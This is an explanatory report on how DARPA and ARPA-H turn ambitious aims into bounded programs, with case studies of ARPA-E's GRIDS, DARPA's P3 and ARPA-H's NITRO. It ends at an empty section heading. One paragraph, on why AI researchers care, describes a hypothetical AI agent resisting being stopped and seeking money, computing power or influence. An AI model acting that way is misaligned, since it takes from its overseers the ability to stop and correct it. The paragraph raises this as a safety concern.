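# DARPA and ARPA-H programs: can ambitious research be run as bounded work?

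## What are DARPA and ARPA-H, and what makes research bounded?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) are US government agencies that pay universities, companies and hospitals to attempt research too risky for most other funders. DARPA is part of the Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, and works on technology for national security. ARPA-H is part of the Department of Health and Human Services and works on medicine.

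DARPA describes its mission as creating and preventing technological surprise. According to its latest budget request, *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026), ARPA-H is paying teams to cure blindness with whole-eye transplants and to print a working human heart. Both agencies pursue these ambitious aims in much smaller pieces, mostly through programs, which are sets of projects that share one technical target and run for a few years. A team that misses its targets can lose its funding before the program ends. This way of funding research is usually called the ARPA model. ARPA-E, in the Department of Energy, and IARPA, which serves the intelligence services, also follow it.

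### From Sputnik to a family of agencies

The Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik 1, into orbit in October 1957. On 7 February 1958, Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) by a departmental directive. According to Windham and Van Atta's *Introduction* to a collection of studies of the agency, President Eisenhower made it responsible for space, missile defense and the detection of nuclear tests. NASA, founded later in 1958, took over the main space programs, and missile defense and test detection eventually moved to other parts of the Defense Department.

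ARPA was left with the vaguer assignment of preventing technological surprise. In the early 1960s it began a set of smaller programs in materials, computing and behavioral science, and its computing office went on to build the ARPANET, the basis of the internet. The agency has started work and then handed it on or dropped it ever since. By 1965 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, Cyrus Vance, favored abolishing it. Its name gained the word "Defense" in 1972, lost it in 1993 and regained it in 1996, as Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues relate in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018).

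The US government was slow to copy DARPA. The Department of Homeland Security set up its own version, HSARPA, in 2002, and IARPA followed in 2006 or 2007 (Azoulay and colleagues give both dates). Congress authorized ARPA-E in 2007 but did not fund it until the economic stimulus act of 2009. ARPA-H began in 2022.

### Money and people

The sums are modest by the standards of federal research, and the staffs are tiny.

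| Agency | Budget, fiscal 2026 | President's request, fiscal 2027 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $4.322 billion | $5.039 billion | about 220 government employees (2016) |
| ARPA-H | $1.5 billion | $945 million | 132 full-time equivalents (2026 estimate) |
| ARPA-E | $350 million | $200.3 million | up to 63 full-time equivalents (2026) |

The ARPA-E figures come from the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. For all three agencies, the 2026 column is the better guide to their current funding. Fiscal 2027 began in October, but at the end of November Congress had still not finished its annual spending bills, and a stopgap law was funding the government through 11 December (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). Congress can also appropriate a different amount from the one the president requests. The White House asked for the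 same $945 million for ARPA-H a year earlier, and Congress appropriated $1.5 billion.

In 2016, DARPA reported having about 220 government employees, including nearly 100 program managers, who together oversaw about 250 programs. Contractors, some of them scientists and engineers with doctorates, support these employees.

ARPA-H is still filling its posts. The Government Accountability Office's *Biomedical Research* (2024) counted 118 employees in July 2024, 66 of them scientific staff. The agency may employ up to 210 people before it has to notify Congress. In early February 2026 it laid off at least 15 people, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *ARPA-H Emerges as Top Longevity Agency Amid Funding and Staffing Fluctuations*. The shortage is worst among program managers, the staff the model most depends on. In fiscal 2025 ARPA-H had 27 of them and a target of 50. It also committed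 only 6.9 percent of its money within a year of receiving it, when its goal was 60 percent.

### Who does what

DARPA and ARPA-H can manage large budgets with small staffs because they do none of the research. Neither agency has its own laboratories, and both choose problems, write agreements and oversee the work of others.

DARPA has three levels of management. The director approves programs and oversees the heads of six technical offices, each covering a broad field such as biology or computing. (DARPA (2026) renamed two of these offices in May, so older accounts use different names.) The office heads supervise the program managers. ARPA-E is smaller, so it has no office level.

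The central figure is the program manager, who proposes a program, persuades senior officials to approve and fund it, writes the public call for proposals, selects the teams and supervises them. Program managers come from universities, industry or elsewhere in government, and leave after a few years. At ARPA-H, candidates have to pitch a program idea to get the job. Richard Van Atta, a defense analyst whose congressional testimony Azoulay and colleagues quote, described DARPA's managers as entrepreneurs who own their programs. Nobody tells them what to do, he said, although the office director and the agency director must both agree before they start.

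The teams that carry out the research are called performers. They may be start-ups, university groups, hospitals, defense contractors or government laboratories. ARPA-H says that program managers set the destination and performers chart the route. A DARPA program typically has a budget of tens of millions of dollars and often funds several projects at once, each run by a different performer with a different technical idea. The program can therefore succeed even if most of its projects fail. When a project works, DARPA passes a proof-of-concept prototype to the military or a company for further development, a step called transition.

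This arrangement divides powers that an independent scientist often has alone. The performer decides how to approach the problem but cannot change what counts as solving it or extend the project's funding. The manager can do both within limits, but does not do the experiments and needs a superior's approval to begin.

### Five limits

In this report, work is bounded when someone limits its goal, time, money and authority in advance, and it ends unless someone renews it. Research can be tightly bounded in one of these respects and loosely in another. For example, a professor on a small fixed salary who is free to study anything until retirement has limited money but hardly any limit on the goal.

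A technical target limits a program's goal to a result that a third party could check. ARPA-H's heart-printing project aims to print a functional human heart in under an hour. So far the team has printed a full-sized heart structure, with its network of vessels, in four hours. Anyone can see from this that printing must become about four times faster and that the structure is not yet a functioning organ. Program managers at both agencies have to justify such targets before a program starts by answering a standard list of questions named after former DARPA director George Heilmeier.

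The most obvious limit is time. DARPA programs last three to five years on average, and ARPA-E programs about three. *Structured for innovation*, DARPA's account of how it organizes its portfolio, describes research programs as finite by nature but their effects as lasting. The short term is also supposed to change how people work. In *our research* (2016), DARPA credited the deadline with producing the agency's characteristic urgency.

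Each program's total budget is capped. ARPA-H also pays the teams it funds only as they meet research milestones, so a team that stalls stops receiving money. With a conventional grant, the recipient can usually count on the money as long as the work continues in good faith.

Authority, meaning what a worker may decide and do without asking, is harder to specify because nobody puts a number on it. A performer under an ARPA-H agreement may choose its methods, but the program manager follows the work closely and may stop or redirect it. Program managers have much more discretion. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, a briefing for members of Congress, treats the trust and autonomy that managers enjoy as a defining feature of the DARPA model. Any claim that the ARPA agencies run on bounded work has to allow for this difference between performers and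 managers.

The last limit is that an ARPA program ends unless someone acts to continue it. Much institutional work continues by default, and anyone who wants to stop it has to assemble the evidence and take the blame. When an ARPA program reaches its final day, the money stops, DARPA moves its resources to other priorities, and anyone who wants the work to go on has to find a new sponsor or win a new award. Work is sometimes renewed. Since 2019, ARPA-E has run a series of competitions called SCALEUP that give further funding to technologies that succeeded in earlier ARPA-E projects, but a team has to apply and an official has to approve the funding.

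ARPA-H says that its NITRO program is making progress toward "eradicating osteoarthritis with a single injection". Taken literally, that goal is open-ended. Osteoarthritis is the breakdown of cartilage and bone in the joints, and because age and injury keep producing new cases, it is difficult to say when anybody could declare it eradicated. Someone pursuing the literal goal would always have reasons to continue and uses for more money, such as treating another joint, developing a cheaper injection or reaching patients who had not yet received the treatment.

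As a hypothetical example, a team in such a program might have eighteen months and a fixed sum to build a knee implant that the body will gradually absorb and that carries a stated load in a laboratory test. (NITRO's performers have made absorbable implants that meet load-bearing requirements.) At month eighteen, someone tests the implant in a press and measures the load it carries. If it fails, the agency can end the project. If it holds, the team has finished, and its success gives it no right to start work on hip implants. The task is the same whether the team's members care deeply about arthritis or only about materials science.

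The ambition remains with the agency, which has no end date and outlasts its programs. DARPA's budget was nearly the same in 2021 ($3.50 billion) as in 1996 ($3.59 billion in 2021 dollars). Congress must renew this funding every year, so DARPA would formally end if Congress didn't act. In practice, renewal is close to automatic, and a stopgap usually funds the agencies when spending bills are late. The ARPA model puts bounded projects inside bounded programs, and those programs inside an institution that is only weakly bounded.

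### Why AI researchers care, and where the numbers come from

This arrangement is of particular interest to people who work on AI safety. An AI agent that pursues an aim without limit may resist being stopped, since that would end its progress, and may seek more money, computing power or influence, since these help with almost any aim. Neither tendency requires malice or a wish to survive. Some argue that we will have to accept this danger if we want AI to do ambitious research, because discovery takes years and nobody can write out the steps beforehand, so the researcher must hold the large aim itself and keep working out what to do next. DARPA and ARPA-H look like a counterexample, because they pursue very large aims through pieces of work that are each limited and easy to end. Whether the counterexample holds up depends on how often the limits actually constrain the work, how good the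 results are, and whether the people involved, whose careers and convictions outlast any program, supply the open-ended drive that the agreements leave out.

DARPA is famous, but outsiders have seldom seen its records. When Azoulay and colleagues surveyed the field in June 2018, they knew of only two academic researchers who had received access to DARPA's internal archives. Those two, Roland and Shiman, used it for a 2002 history of the Strategic Computing Initiative, the agency's attempt to build machine intelligence. Other scholars had worked from interviews, oral histories and outside records such as invention disclosures. The only quantitative study of internal program data from any ARPA agency at the time was Goldstein and Kearney's study of ARPA-E.

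Most of the numbers on how managers treat projects therefore describe ARPA-E, which has less than a tenth of DARPA's budget and works on energy technology. DARPA also works beside armed services that may buy what it develops, while ARPA-E's teams mostly have to look for private investors and customers, and these differences could matter. The scholars also have some connection to ARPA-E. Goldstein and Kearney wrote *Funding Breakthrough Research* with two others, and all four took part in the National Academies' 2017 review of the agency, two as committee members and two as consultants.

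Even with better access, this kind of research would be hard to evaluate, because its returns are so uneven that one success can justify many failures. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that politicians give an agency enough time for anyone to measure how often a one-in-a-thousand idea turns up. By 2018, ARPA-E had not produced a success on the scale of the internet. Its data are much more useful for studying when managers stop a project than for judging whether the model produces breakthroughs.

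## How is a broad ambition turned into a measurable target?

At the ARPA agencies, a program manager's first task is to choose the targets that a project can later be stopped for missing. Azoulay and colleagues report that at ARPA-E this can take up to 18 months of a program director's 36-month contract, so directors typically create only one program before leaving.

### From idea to call for proposals

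The program manager has to narrow the agency's whole mission to a much smaller goal. ARPA-E's staff begin by searching for "white space", which can be a technical approach that hardly anyone has tried or a gap that other funders have left. The agency can influence the search through hiring, for instance by recruiting a geologist in the hope of a geothermal energy program, but it leaves the new program director fairly free to explore. The director visits laboratories and companies and holds workshops where researchers argue about what is feasible.

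DARPA's managers do much the same, and also ask the armed services what they need. *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, by Cheney and Van Atta, describes a typical pattern in which the manager learns of a need from the military and gets a sense from researchers of what has recently become possible. The manager then builds a program whose goals are aggressive but attainable within a set time and budget. Many programs depart from this pattern. Some began with a director's personal interest or pressure from Congress, and several of the people Cheney and Van Atta interviewed thought their own program was unusual for DARPA.

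If an idea sounds impossible, a DARPA manager may first fund a seedling, a small, quick study of whether it could work. Ranka, who managed programs at DARPA from 2008 to 2013, says in *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation* that a seedling should move people "from disbelief to doubt". He also expected a manager to have done rough calculations and worked out at least one technical route, which managers call the straw man, in enough detail to estimate its cost and schedule. Teams may propose something quite different, and the manager should want them to, but the straw man gives some assurance that the target is not absurd.

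The program director then pitches the program. ARPA-E borrowed a norm called constructive confrontation from Andy Grove, the former head of Intel, which lets anyone challenge an idea's technical merits without fear of reprisal. Former program directors consulted for the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) said the worst outcome of a first pitch is that nobody challenges it. The agency's leaders either accept the program or ask the director to explore it further. At DARPA, Ranka says, approval can take anywhere from a few weeks to years.

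Once a program is approved, the manager writes the public call for proposals, which at DARPA is a Broad Agency Announcement. It explains the program's metrics and how the agency will judge bids. Ranka says that writing the call takes about a month, teams have 45 to 60 days to reply, evaluation takes two months, and contracts take another three. He puts the total at about six months, although these stages add up to nearly eight. An ARPA-E program might then divide $30 million among ten teams.

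### The Heilmeier Catechism

While designing a program, managers work toward answers to eight questions from George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977. Under Ranka's rule, a program is not ready to start until every question has an answer.

The first question is what the manager is trying to do, stated without jargon. "Advance electrochemical science" doesn't answer it, because that names a field rather than a result. To answer plainly, the manager has to say what somebody will be able to do at the end of the program that nobody can do now.

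Heilmeier next asks how people solve the problem today and where current practice falls short. This stops a manager from paying for something that already exists. It can also show that a problem needs no research. Ranka advises looking first for a simple solution, including a non-technical one.

The manager must then say what is new in the approach and why it should succeed. The first requirement rules out methods that have already disappointed, and the second rules out new ideas that nobody has a reason to believe in. Ranka found that most of the ideas people brought to DARPA as new had come up repeatedly and had known flaws.

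The bluntest question, "Who cares?", rules out impressive results that nobody would use. Ranka contrasts a twofold improvement at ten times the cost with a tenfold improvement at half the cost. Heilmeier applied a similar test himself. By the summer of 1975, two companies had credible designs for an aircraft that enemy radar would struggle to detect. Cheney and Van Atta relate that he insisted the program not go ahead without the Air Force's backing. The Air Force doubted the plane's value and agreed only on condition that the money did not come from its existing programs, especially the one that became the F-16.

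A risky program can pass the question about risks, but only if its manager has worked out what could go wrong and how they would respond. Ranka estimates that only five or ten DARPA programs in a hundred meet their goals and reach users. In his view, the agency counts a program as a failure if the manager misunderstood the problem or chose poor metrics, but not merely because the problem proved too hard.

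Asking how much the program will cost and how long it will take rules out research that continues until it works. It also makes the other answers more honest, since a manager can promise almost anything if there is no deadline.

The last question is what the mid-term and final "exams" will be. The final exam defines success in advance, so a team cannot later present whatever it found as its original goal. The mid-term exam lets the manager save or redirect money that has not yet been spent. Both work best when they measure a capability rather than a method, because teams with competing designs can then take the same test.

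An exam can still turn out to be a poor measure. Researchers learn things during a program that nobody knew when the manager set the target, and Ranka accepts that metrics may change as a result. But the freedom to change metrics also lets a manager lower a good target that the teams are about to miss. A good set of answers doesn't predict success either. Ranka knows ways to tell that nobody has thought a new program through, but no way to tell whether it will work.

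### Grid storage at $100 per kilowatt-hour

In 2010 ARPA-E started a program called GRIDS, with 12 projects and $27.7 million. Its aims, according to ARPA-E's *Grid-Scale Renewable Energy Storage Program* (2012), included connecting renewable sources to the grid and making the grid strong and efficient. Wind and solar output varies with the weather, and the grid could store little electricity. Nobody could say when a grid had become strong enough, so the program needed a narrower goal. It sought storage that would work anywhere on the grid and require an investment of less than $100 per kilowatt-hour of capacity. ARPA-E would not fund applicants unless they projected that their technology could reach $100.

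The $100 target was based on the cost of pumped hydropower, in which operators pump water uphill and later release it through turbines. Pumped hydro was cheap but suited only a handful of places. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Arpa-E's $85 Million Plan to Build a Battery*, the aim was to make batteries as cheap. This mattered to buyers because a battery at that cost, usable almost anywhere, would let utilities build storage where pumped hydro was unsuitable. The target also made it possible to compare very different battery chemistries on one scale, and Azoulay and colleagues note that $100 later became the industry's de facto benchmark.

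The purchase price is only part of the cost of storage, however. A battery that costs $100 per kilowatt-hour and lasts 5,000 charges has a capital cost of about two cents for each kilowatt-hour it delivers, ignoring interest and wear. If it lasts only 500 charges, that cost rises to twenty cents, even though the battery still meets the price target. ARPA-E evidently saw this problem, because *IEEE Spectrum* lists two companion goals: a life of 5,000 cycles and a round-trip efficiency of at least 80 percent, which means the battery loses at most a fifth of the electricity between charging and discharging.

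The right price target also depends on how long the storage must last. At $100 per kilowatt-hour, a battery that supplies one kilowatt for four hours costs $400, and one that supplies it for 100 hours costs $10,000. That price can be attractive for covering an evening but far too high for covering a windless week. In 2018 ARPA-E began a separate program, DAYS, for storage lasting 10 to 100 hours. At the time, advanced grid batteries typically ran for 15 minutes to about four hours, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Rick Perry's DOE thinks 100 hours of energy storage is the answer* (2018).

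The word "projected" adds a further difficulty. A team with a few laboratory cells can count their cycles but cannot measure what a factory will one day charge for a finished product. It has to assume a production volume, material prices and a manufacturing yield, and optimistic assumptions can bring almost any design under $100. In a 2016 review of its projects, ARPA-E wrote that its most successful grid batteries had "demonstrated the potential" for $100 per kilowatt-hour at the level of the battery pack. Demonstrating the potential is a weaker result than selling a pack at that price, and a complete installation also needs power electronics, land and labor.

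Even a cheap battery may find few buyers. Storage lasting ten hours or more has been slow to reach the market, partly because it has less of a track record, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Energy Dome, Invinity, Form, Redflow projects among DOE's US$325 million LDES winners*. Azoulay and colleagues note that a three-year storage project can be a tremendous success and still have no visible effect on the market or the environment for decades. ARPA-E could judge the projects against the $100 target within three years, but the target did not measure whether the grid would improve.

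### An outbreak treatment in 60 days

DARPA's Pandemic Prevention Platform (P3) turned a broad ambition into deadlines. DARPA's *Removing the Viral Threat* (2017) announced a four-year program to halt any viral outbreak before it became a pandemic. The program aimed to get a protective treatment to health providers within 60 days after a pathogen was identified, and to have it protect patients within three days of a dose.

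The plan was to find antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to block a virus, in the blood of people who had recovered. Manufacturers normally grow such antibodies in large steel tanks. To save time, P3's teams would give patients DNA or RNA instructions so that their own cells made the antibody. DARPA identified three bottlenecks: growing enough virus for laboratory tests, making the antibodies more potent, and getting the genetic instructions into the body. Teams had to combine their solutions and test them in five simulated outbreaks. In two of these, DARPA would choose the virus and keep its identity secret until the timed test began. This is a good test because teams can't prepare for a specific virus in advance, and a team that excels at one step but is slow at another still fails.

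The start and end points of the 60 days varied between documents. The launch announcement counted from the identification of the pathogen, but DARPA (2018) counted from when a team first obtained a sample containing it. Inside Government Contracts' *DARPA Seeks to Establish New Platforms for Developing Medical Countermeasures* (2017), a law firm's summary of the call for proposals, describes a required animal study, which is far short of a treatment that doctors can use. In that study, a team had to show protection within 60 to 90 days of beginning to grow the virus.

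These differences affect who passed. In a trial run against the 2009 pandemic flu, the Canadian company AbCellera took 55 days to find antibodies and show that they protected mice, according to Xconomy's *AbCellera's Coronavirus "Neutralizing" Antibody Leads Enter Screening*. Vanderbilt University's team took 78 days to get from a blood sample to a Zika protection study in primates. That missed a 60-day limit but met the 90-day goal that Vanderbilt University Medical Center gave for this first sprint. James Crowe, who led the team, recalled in IEEE EMBS's *From "ridiculous" DARPA challenge to COVID-19 prevention and treatment* that everyone had thought the program's goal ridiculous, because the fastest drug programs usually took two to five years.

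COVID-19 arrived about halfway through the program and was a harder test than any DARPA had planned. Vanderbilt handed antibodies to its commercial partners 24 days after receiving a blood sample. All four teams identified antibodies in under 90 days, according to DARPA (2020). Turning them into medicines took much longer. At about 150 days, AstraZeneca's product had only begun its first safety trial, according to Palca (2020) in *Coronavirus Challenges Pandemic Preparedness Program*. Bamlanivimab, the antibody AbCellera developed with Eli Lilly, won emergency authorization in the United States on 9 November 2020, just over eight months after AbCellera received its sample.

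P3 therefore missed its target, as worded in 2017, during the pandemic. The weakest part was the use of genetic instructions to make antibodies in the body, which DARPA had counted on to save time. Bamlanivimab was a conventionally manufactured protein, and in September 2020 a researcher told Palca that the RNA method still required more RNA than anyone could inject into an arm muscle. In *Phase 1, dose-escalation trial of the safety and pharmacokinetics*, Tebas, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave healthy volunteers DNA instructions for two coronavirus antibodies and detected the antibodies in all 39 people they could evaluate. This was the first demonstration in humans that DNA instructions can produce a working pair of antibodies, more than eight years after P3 began.

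DARPA's *Adept/P3* says the program convincingly demonstrated that researchers can find and test antibodies in a few months instead of years. That seems fair, although Anthony Fauci, then head of the US infectious disease institute, told Palca that antibody technology in general had been advancing quickly. But this is an easier test than the one DARPA set at the start. Because the original target was a number, an outsider can see that the test changed and measure how far the program fell short.

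The deadline addressed the main concern in an outbreak response, since a treatment loses much of its value if it arrives after the virus has spread. But the clock started with the blood sample, so the deadline did not include the wait for one. AbCellera did not get its sample until the end of February 2020, over a month after Vanderbilt received blood from the first American case. The deadline also did not measure supply. The call for proposals asked teams to show that they could scale up to as many as 20,000 doses, and Crowe worried that even the million doses manufacturers were discussing would cover less than one percent of Americans. Finally, meeting the deadline did not ensure that a treatment would stay effective. The US Food and Drug Administration revoked bamlanivimab's authorization for use on its own in April 2021 because resistant variants had spread, as FDA's *Frequently Asked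 Questions on the Revocation of the Emergency Use Authorization* (2021) explains.

### Which problems suit the model?

Azoulay and colleagues call a suitable problem "ARPA-ble". It must fall under a clear mission, so that a manager can work backward from the capability people want to the research it requires. The mission must also break down into quantifiable goals, and into sub-goals with measures of progress, so that the exams have something to test.

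An ARPA program should target a young technology. Azoulay and colleagues describe progress as an S-shaped curve of performance against research effort. Early effort yields little, then performance climbs steeply, and finally each improvement takes more effort than the last. The ARPA model suits the start of the curve, where the technology exists but few people have explored it. A technology near the top needs patient refinement, which industry usually has good reason to pay for.

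The remaining condition is that something in the market keeps good ideas from reaching users. A new energy technology often needs a lot of capital before it earns anything, and it has to compete with established suppliers from the start. In defense, secrecy rules may prevent a company from selling its invention to other customers. Where such obstacles are absent, private investors may fund the work without a government program.

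Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the BRAIN Initiative of the National Institutes of Health qualifies. It set out to revolutionize our understanding of the human brain, and they point out that nobody has a practical way to measure how well scientists understand the brain. A manager could always find something to count, such as the number of neurons that an instrument records at once, but a team could record every neuron in a brain and still be unable to explain how it forms a memory. Progress on the $100 storage target is a better measure, though an incomplete one, because cheaper storage is itself part of what people want from a better grid. An ARPA program might well build the instrument, but someone else would have to judge whether it helped anyone understand the brain better.

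Medicine is a harder case, and it matters because ARPA-H works there. Azoulay and colleagues contrast energy with drug development, where a start-up can take a new drug through early clinical trials and then sell itself to a larger firm that completes the development. A strict reading of the market condition would exclude most drug research from the model.

P3 was a drug program, but it still meets the condition if one considers the particular product instead of the whole industry. In Statecraft's *How to Build a Flying Ebola Hospital*, a veteran of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency that helps turn early research into products, recalls that companies had no commercial reason to develop an Ebola treatment before a major epidemic. The same is true of an undiscovered virus. A program for a common disease such as osteoarthritis, the target of ARPA-H's NITRO, would have to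 be justified by a more specific obstacle, since there are plenty of patients to sell to.

P3 also meets the other conditions, though less fully than it first appears to. Its mission was clear, and days are easy to count. But it combined technologies of very different maturity. Antibody discovery was already improving fast, and that part succeeded. Delivering antibodies as DNA or RNA was at a much earlier stage. Because a young technology has more room for a large gain but makes any deadline closer to a guess, delivery fit the youth condition better but was less likely to be ready in four years.

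If companies will not develop a product because nobody is buying, there may still be no buyer when the program ends. In *A New Model for Philanthropy?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a former technology executive asks what will replace the Defense Department's purchasing power for agencies that lack a military customer. As an example of a solution, he cites the government's advance commitment to buy hundreds of millions of doses of COVID-19 vaccine, which complemented DARPA's earlier investment in the RNA technology. Manufacturers took up P3's antibodies in 2020 because the pandemic had created demand. Without that demand, a team could have passed every test and still had no one to take its treatment further.

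## How do phases, milestones and go/no-go decisions work?

After an ARPA agency chooses its teams, it divides their work into phases and pays for one phase at a time. Within a phase, each team works toward milestones, which are results it must show by set dates. The agency then reviews the team's progress and decides whether to pay for the next phase.

NITRO, the osteoarthritis program, was the first program ARPA-H launched. It is a useful case because the agency published detailed rules before choosing any teams, and some teams have now reached the second phase.

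### What ARPA-H asked for

Doctors can relieve the pain of osteoarthritis or replace the joint, but they have no treatment that reverses the damage. In *Novel Innovations for Tissue Regeneration in Osteoarthritis (NITRO)* (2023), ARPA-H called for proposals to make joints heal themselves. It divided the problem into three technical areas: bone, cartilage and whole knees.

For bone, a team has to develop an injection that regrows the layer beneath the cartilage. For cartilage, it has to develop two treatments, one injected into a single joint and one that travels through the body to reach many joints at once. Any team that takes on one tissue must take on the other, because the disease damages both. The knee area is for patients with too little tissue left to regrow. Teams must develop two versions of a living replacement knee with no permanent metal, one that can be made from donor cells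 in under 24 hours and one that can be made from the patient's own cells in under 30 days.

ARPA-H ruled out treatments that only slow the disease but left the method open, so teams could propose drugs, cells, genetic engineering or printed scaffolds. The agency described its metrics as "bounding the scope of effort" while leaving as much room as possible for invention.

The program runs for five years. Its Phase 1 is laboratory research. The Phase I clinical trial, the first test of a treatment in people, comes at the end of the program's Phase 2.

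| Stage | Length | Injected treatments must | Living knees must |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: discovery | 24 months | regrow bone and cartilage at every stage of the disease, in the laboratory or in small animals | bear loads, suit the individual patient and be absorbable |
| Phase 2: animal tests | 18 months | restore full function within three months, with at least 85 percent success | restore full function within four to six weeks and stay stable for a year, with at least 85 percent success |
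| Phase 2: first human trial | 18 months | meet all the earlier criteria in people | meet all the earlier criteria in people |

ARPA-H published these precise-looking numbers before it had the test that would produce them. Researchers disagreed about which large animal best represents human osteoarthritis, and the agency convened meetings to settle on one by mid-2025, more than a year after the teams started work. The pain target has a similar weakness because it requires a score below 3 on a ten-point scale that patients normally fill in themselves. In the animal tests, someone else has to judge how much pain the animal is in.

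### Milestones, reports and payment

ARPA-H fixed the metrics for each phase, and applicants proposed their own criteria for judging progress in between. The two sides then negotiated the terms of each award, but ARPA-H told applicants in its *NITRO Frequently Asked Questions* that the timetable would not change and that every team would start at Phase 1, even if its treatment was already in clinical trials.

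A milestone can be a result or a completed task, and NITRO has both. Regrowing a damaged joint is a result, and a team may do everything right and still not achieve it. Sending the Food and Drug Administration documents for an early consultation is a task, which a competent team can nearly always finish on time. The mix determines who carries the risk. An agency that pays only for completed tasks can end up paying in full for a treatment that doesn't work. If it pays only for results, the team bears the cost of failures that nobody could have predicted, and a small company might not survive one.

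NITRO teams also send ARPA-H technical and financial reports every month and discuss them with the program manager's staff. The agency can ask for a team's data, and outside laboratories may check some of the findings, so the manager has many chances to notice problems before a formal review. *CU-Led Project Targets Osteoarthritis Reversal, Human Trials by 2028* (Casey, 2026) reports that researchers on the team led by the University of Colorado Boulder appreciated this oversight. However, they had just won a second phase, and a team that had lost its funding might view the oversight less favorably.

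ARPA-H usually funds work through an Other Transaction agreement. ARPA-H's *Making Joints Heal Themselves* (2023), a briefing for NITRO applicants, describes this as a binding agreement to which many of the usual contracting laws do not apply. The two sides can negotiate payments, patents and data rights much as two companies would. The agreement differs from a standard federal contract, which must follow extensive procurement rules, and from a grant, which supports work for a public purpose with little government involvement.

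An Other Transaction allows an agency to pay for results but does not require it to. ARPA-H told NITRO applicants that an agreement might instead provide fixed support or funding based on a team's expenditure. It also offered cooperative agreements, which resemble grants except that the government is closely involved in the work. In describing the awards it made, ARPA-H said each team's funding depended on meeting "aggressive milestones" specific to its project.

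Suppose a team has an agreement worth $10 million for its first phase. It receives $2 million for a detailed research plan, $3 million when its drug regrows cartilage in a dish and $5 million when the drug repairs knees in rabbits. If the rabbit study fails, the agency keeps the last $5 million and the team does not recover what it spent on the study. If the agency had agreed to reimburse costs instead, it would have paid for the rabbit study regardless of the result.

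A team that misses a milestone can lose a payment, while a no-go decision ends its place in the program. ARPA-H can make that decision without cancelling an agreement midway, because it treats later periods of work as options it can decline. For example, Case Western Reserve University announced a NITRO contract worth $20.4 million in the first phase, with another $27.3 million to follow only if the team met certain milestones.

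### Five possible decisions

After a go/no-go review, the agency can continue a project as planned, expand it, shrink it, redirect it toward a different approach or stop it.

The intermediate options matter because projects seldom succeed or fail as a whole. A NITRO team might reach a decision point with a bone treatment that works, a cartilage injection that partly works and a systemic drug that made the animals ill. The agency would do better to drop the drug and spend the money on improving the injection than to stop the team or let it continue unchanged. The new direction may also require new people, and ARPA-H considers changes to a NITRO team case by case.

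More options also make it easier to avoid the unpleasant one, stopping the project. A manager who has lost faith in a project can redirect it and wait another year, which looks like active management. An agency can make this harder by writing down in advance when a project must stop.

Twelve months into Phase 2 of its NITRO program, ARPA-H reviews each team's results in large animals, along with the safety studies that regulators require before a human trial. A team that has not performed "satisfactorily" leaves the program. That word gives the agency some discretion, even though the metrics are numerical. ARPA-H also reserved the right to drop a team for missing its targets on equitable access, so a team could have an effective treatment and still be dropped.

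For the knee implants, the rule conflicts with the metrics. A team has to show that an implant stays stable for at least 12 months, but the review takes place 12 months into the phase. Unless surgeons operate on the animals by the first day of the phase, the reviewers will have to either postpone the review or decide before the stability test is over.

These rules apply only when an agency ends work because of a team's results. An agency may also end work for reasons outside the project, such as a budget cut.

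### Three of five teams advance

ARPA-H chose five teams in 2024, with awards that could total about $184 million. The award figures below come from the institutions' announcements, including Duke University's *Duke Awarded Up to $33 Million to Develop OA Therapies*, Columbia University's *Columbia Research Team Awarded $39M to Develop a Living Knee Replacement* and CU Boulder's *A simple shot shows promise to reverse osteoarthritis within weeks* (2026). WashU Medicine gave the figure for Washington University.

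| Lead institution | Approach | Maximum award | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke University | drugs released slowly in the body | $33 million | advanced to Phase 2 |
| University of Colorado Boulder | drug-releasing particles and engineered proteins | $33.5 million | advanced to Phase 2 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | "smart cell" therapy | $31 million | not named in the announcement |
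| Columbia University | living knee on a printed scaffold | $39 million | advanced to Phase 2 |
| Case Western Reserve University | modular living knee | $47.7 million | not named in the announcement |

In April 2026, ARPA-H announced that Duke, Colorado and Columbia would continue. The agency would have accepted laboratory results alone for the injected treatments, but Duke and Colorado had also tested theirs in animals. Colorado reported that injured and arthritic joints returned to a healthy state within four to eight weeks of an injection. Duke said its drugs had restored joint tissue to near-normal levels and reduced signs of pain.

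This evidence is encouraging but early. According to HealthDay's *Scientists Test New Ways to Regrow Joints Damaged by Arthritis* (2026), the teams had tested their methods only in small animals. The Colorado team had not yet published its animal results, so outside scientists could not check whether the results met the metrics. Duke's "near-normal" result may also fall slightly short of the original target, a joint with no sign of the disease.

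It is less clear what happened to the teams at Washington University and Case Western. ARPA-H referred to "the teams and assets selected for continued funding", which suggests that it didn't select everything. But CU Boulder described its team as one of the first to advance, and Columbia University's *Can This “Living Knee” Revolutionize Joint Replacement?* calls its team the first in the knee area to win approval. Both descriptions suggest that other teams could still follow. A delay is also possible. Case Western's researchers had hoped to have a proof-of-concept device within two years, according to University Hospitals (2025), the team's clinical partner. ARPA-H may have stopped one or both teams, or it may have given them more time, so the evidence doesn't establish that there were two no-go decisions.

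This uncertainty makes the model harder to study from outside. Agencies and universities announce the projects that pass a review but have little reason to publicize the ones that don't.

Some of the teams that advanced may still have lost part of their original project. All three of Duke's treatments and both versions of Columbia's knee went forward. ARPA-H lists two treatments for Colorado, both of which doctors would deliver directly into the joint. But the original rules also required every cartilage team to develop a systemic treatment. Unless Colorado has one that ARPA-H did not mention, the agency seems to have narrowed the project or relaxed the requirement.

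Duke's budget may have shrunk too. The university received $13 million for the first phase and may now receive up to $12.5 million more, for a total of up to $25.5 million. The original maximum was $33 million. The $7.5 million difference could be a cut, or ARPA-H could be holding it back for the human trial.

### Is NITRO on schedule?

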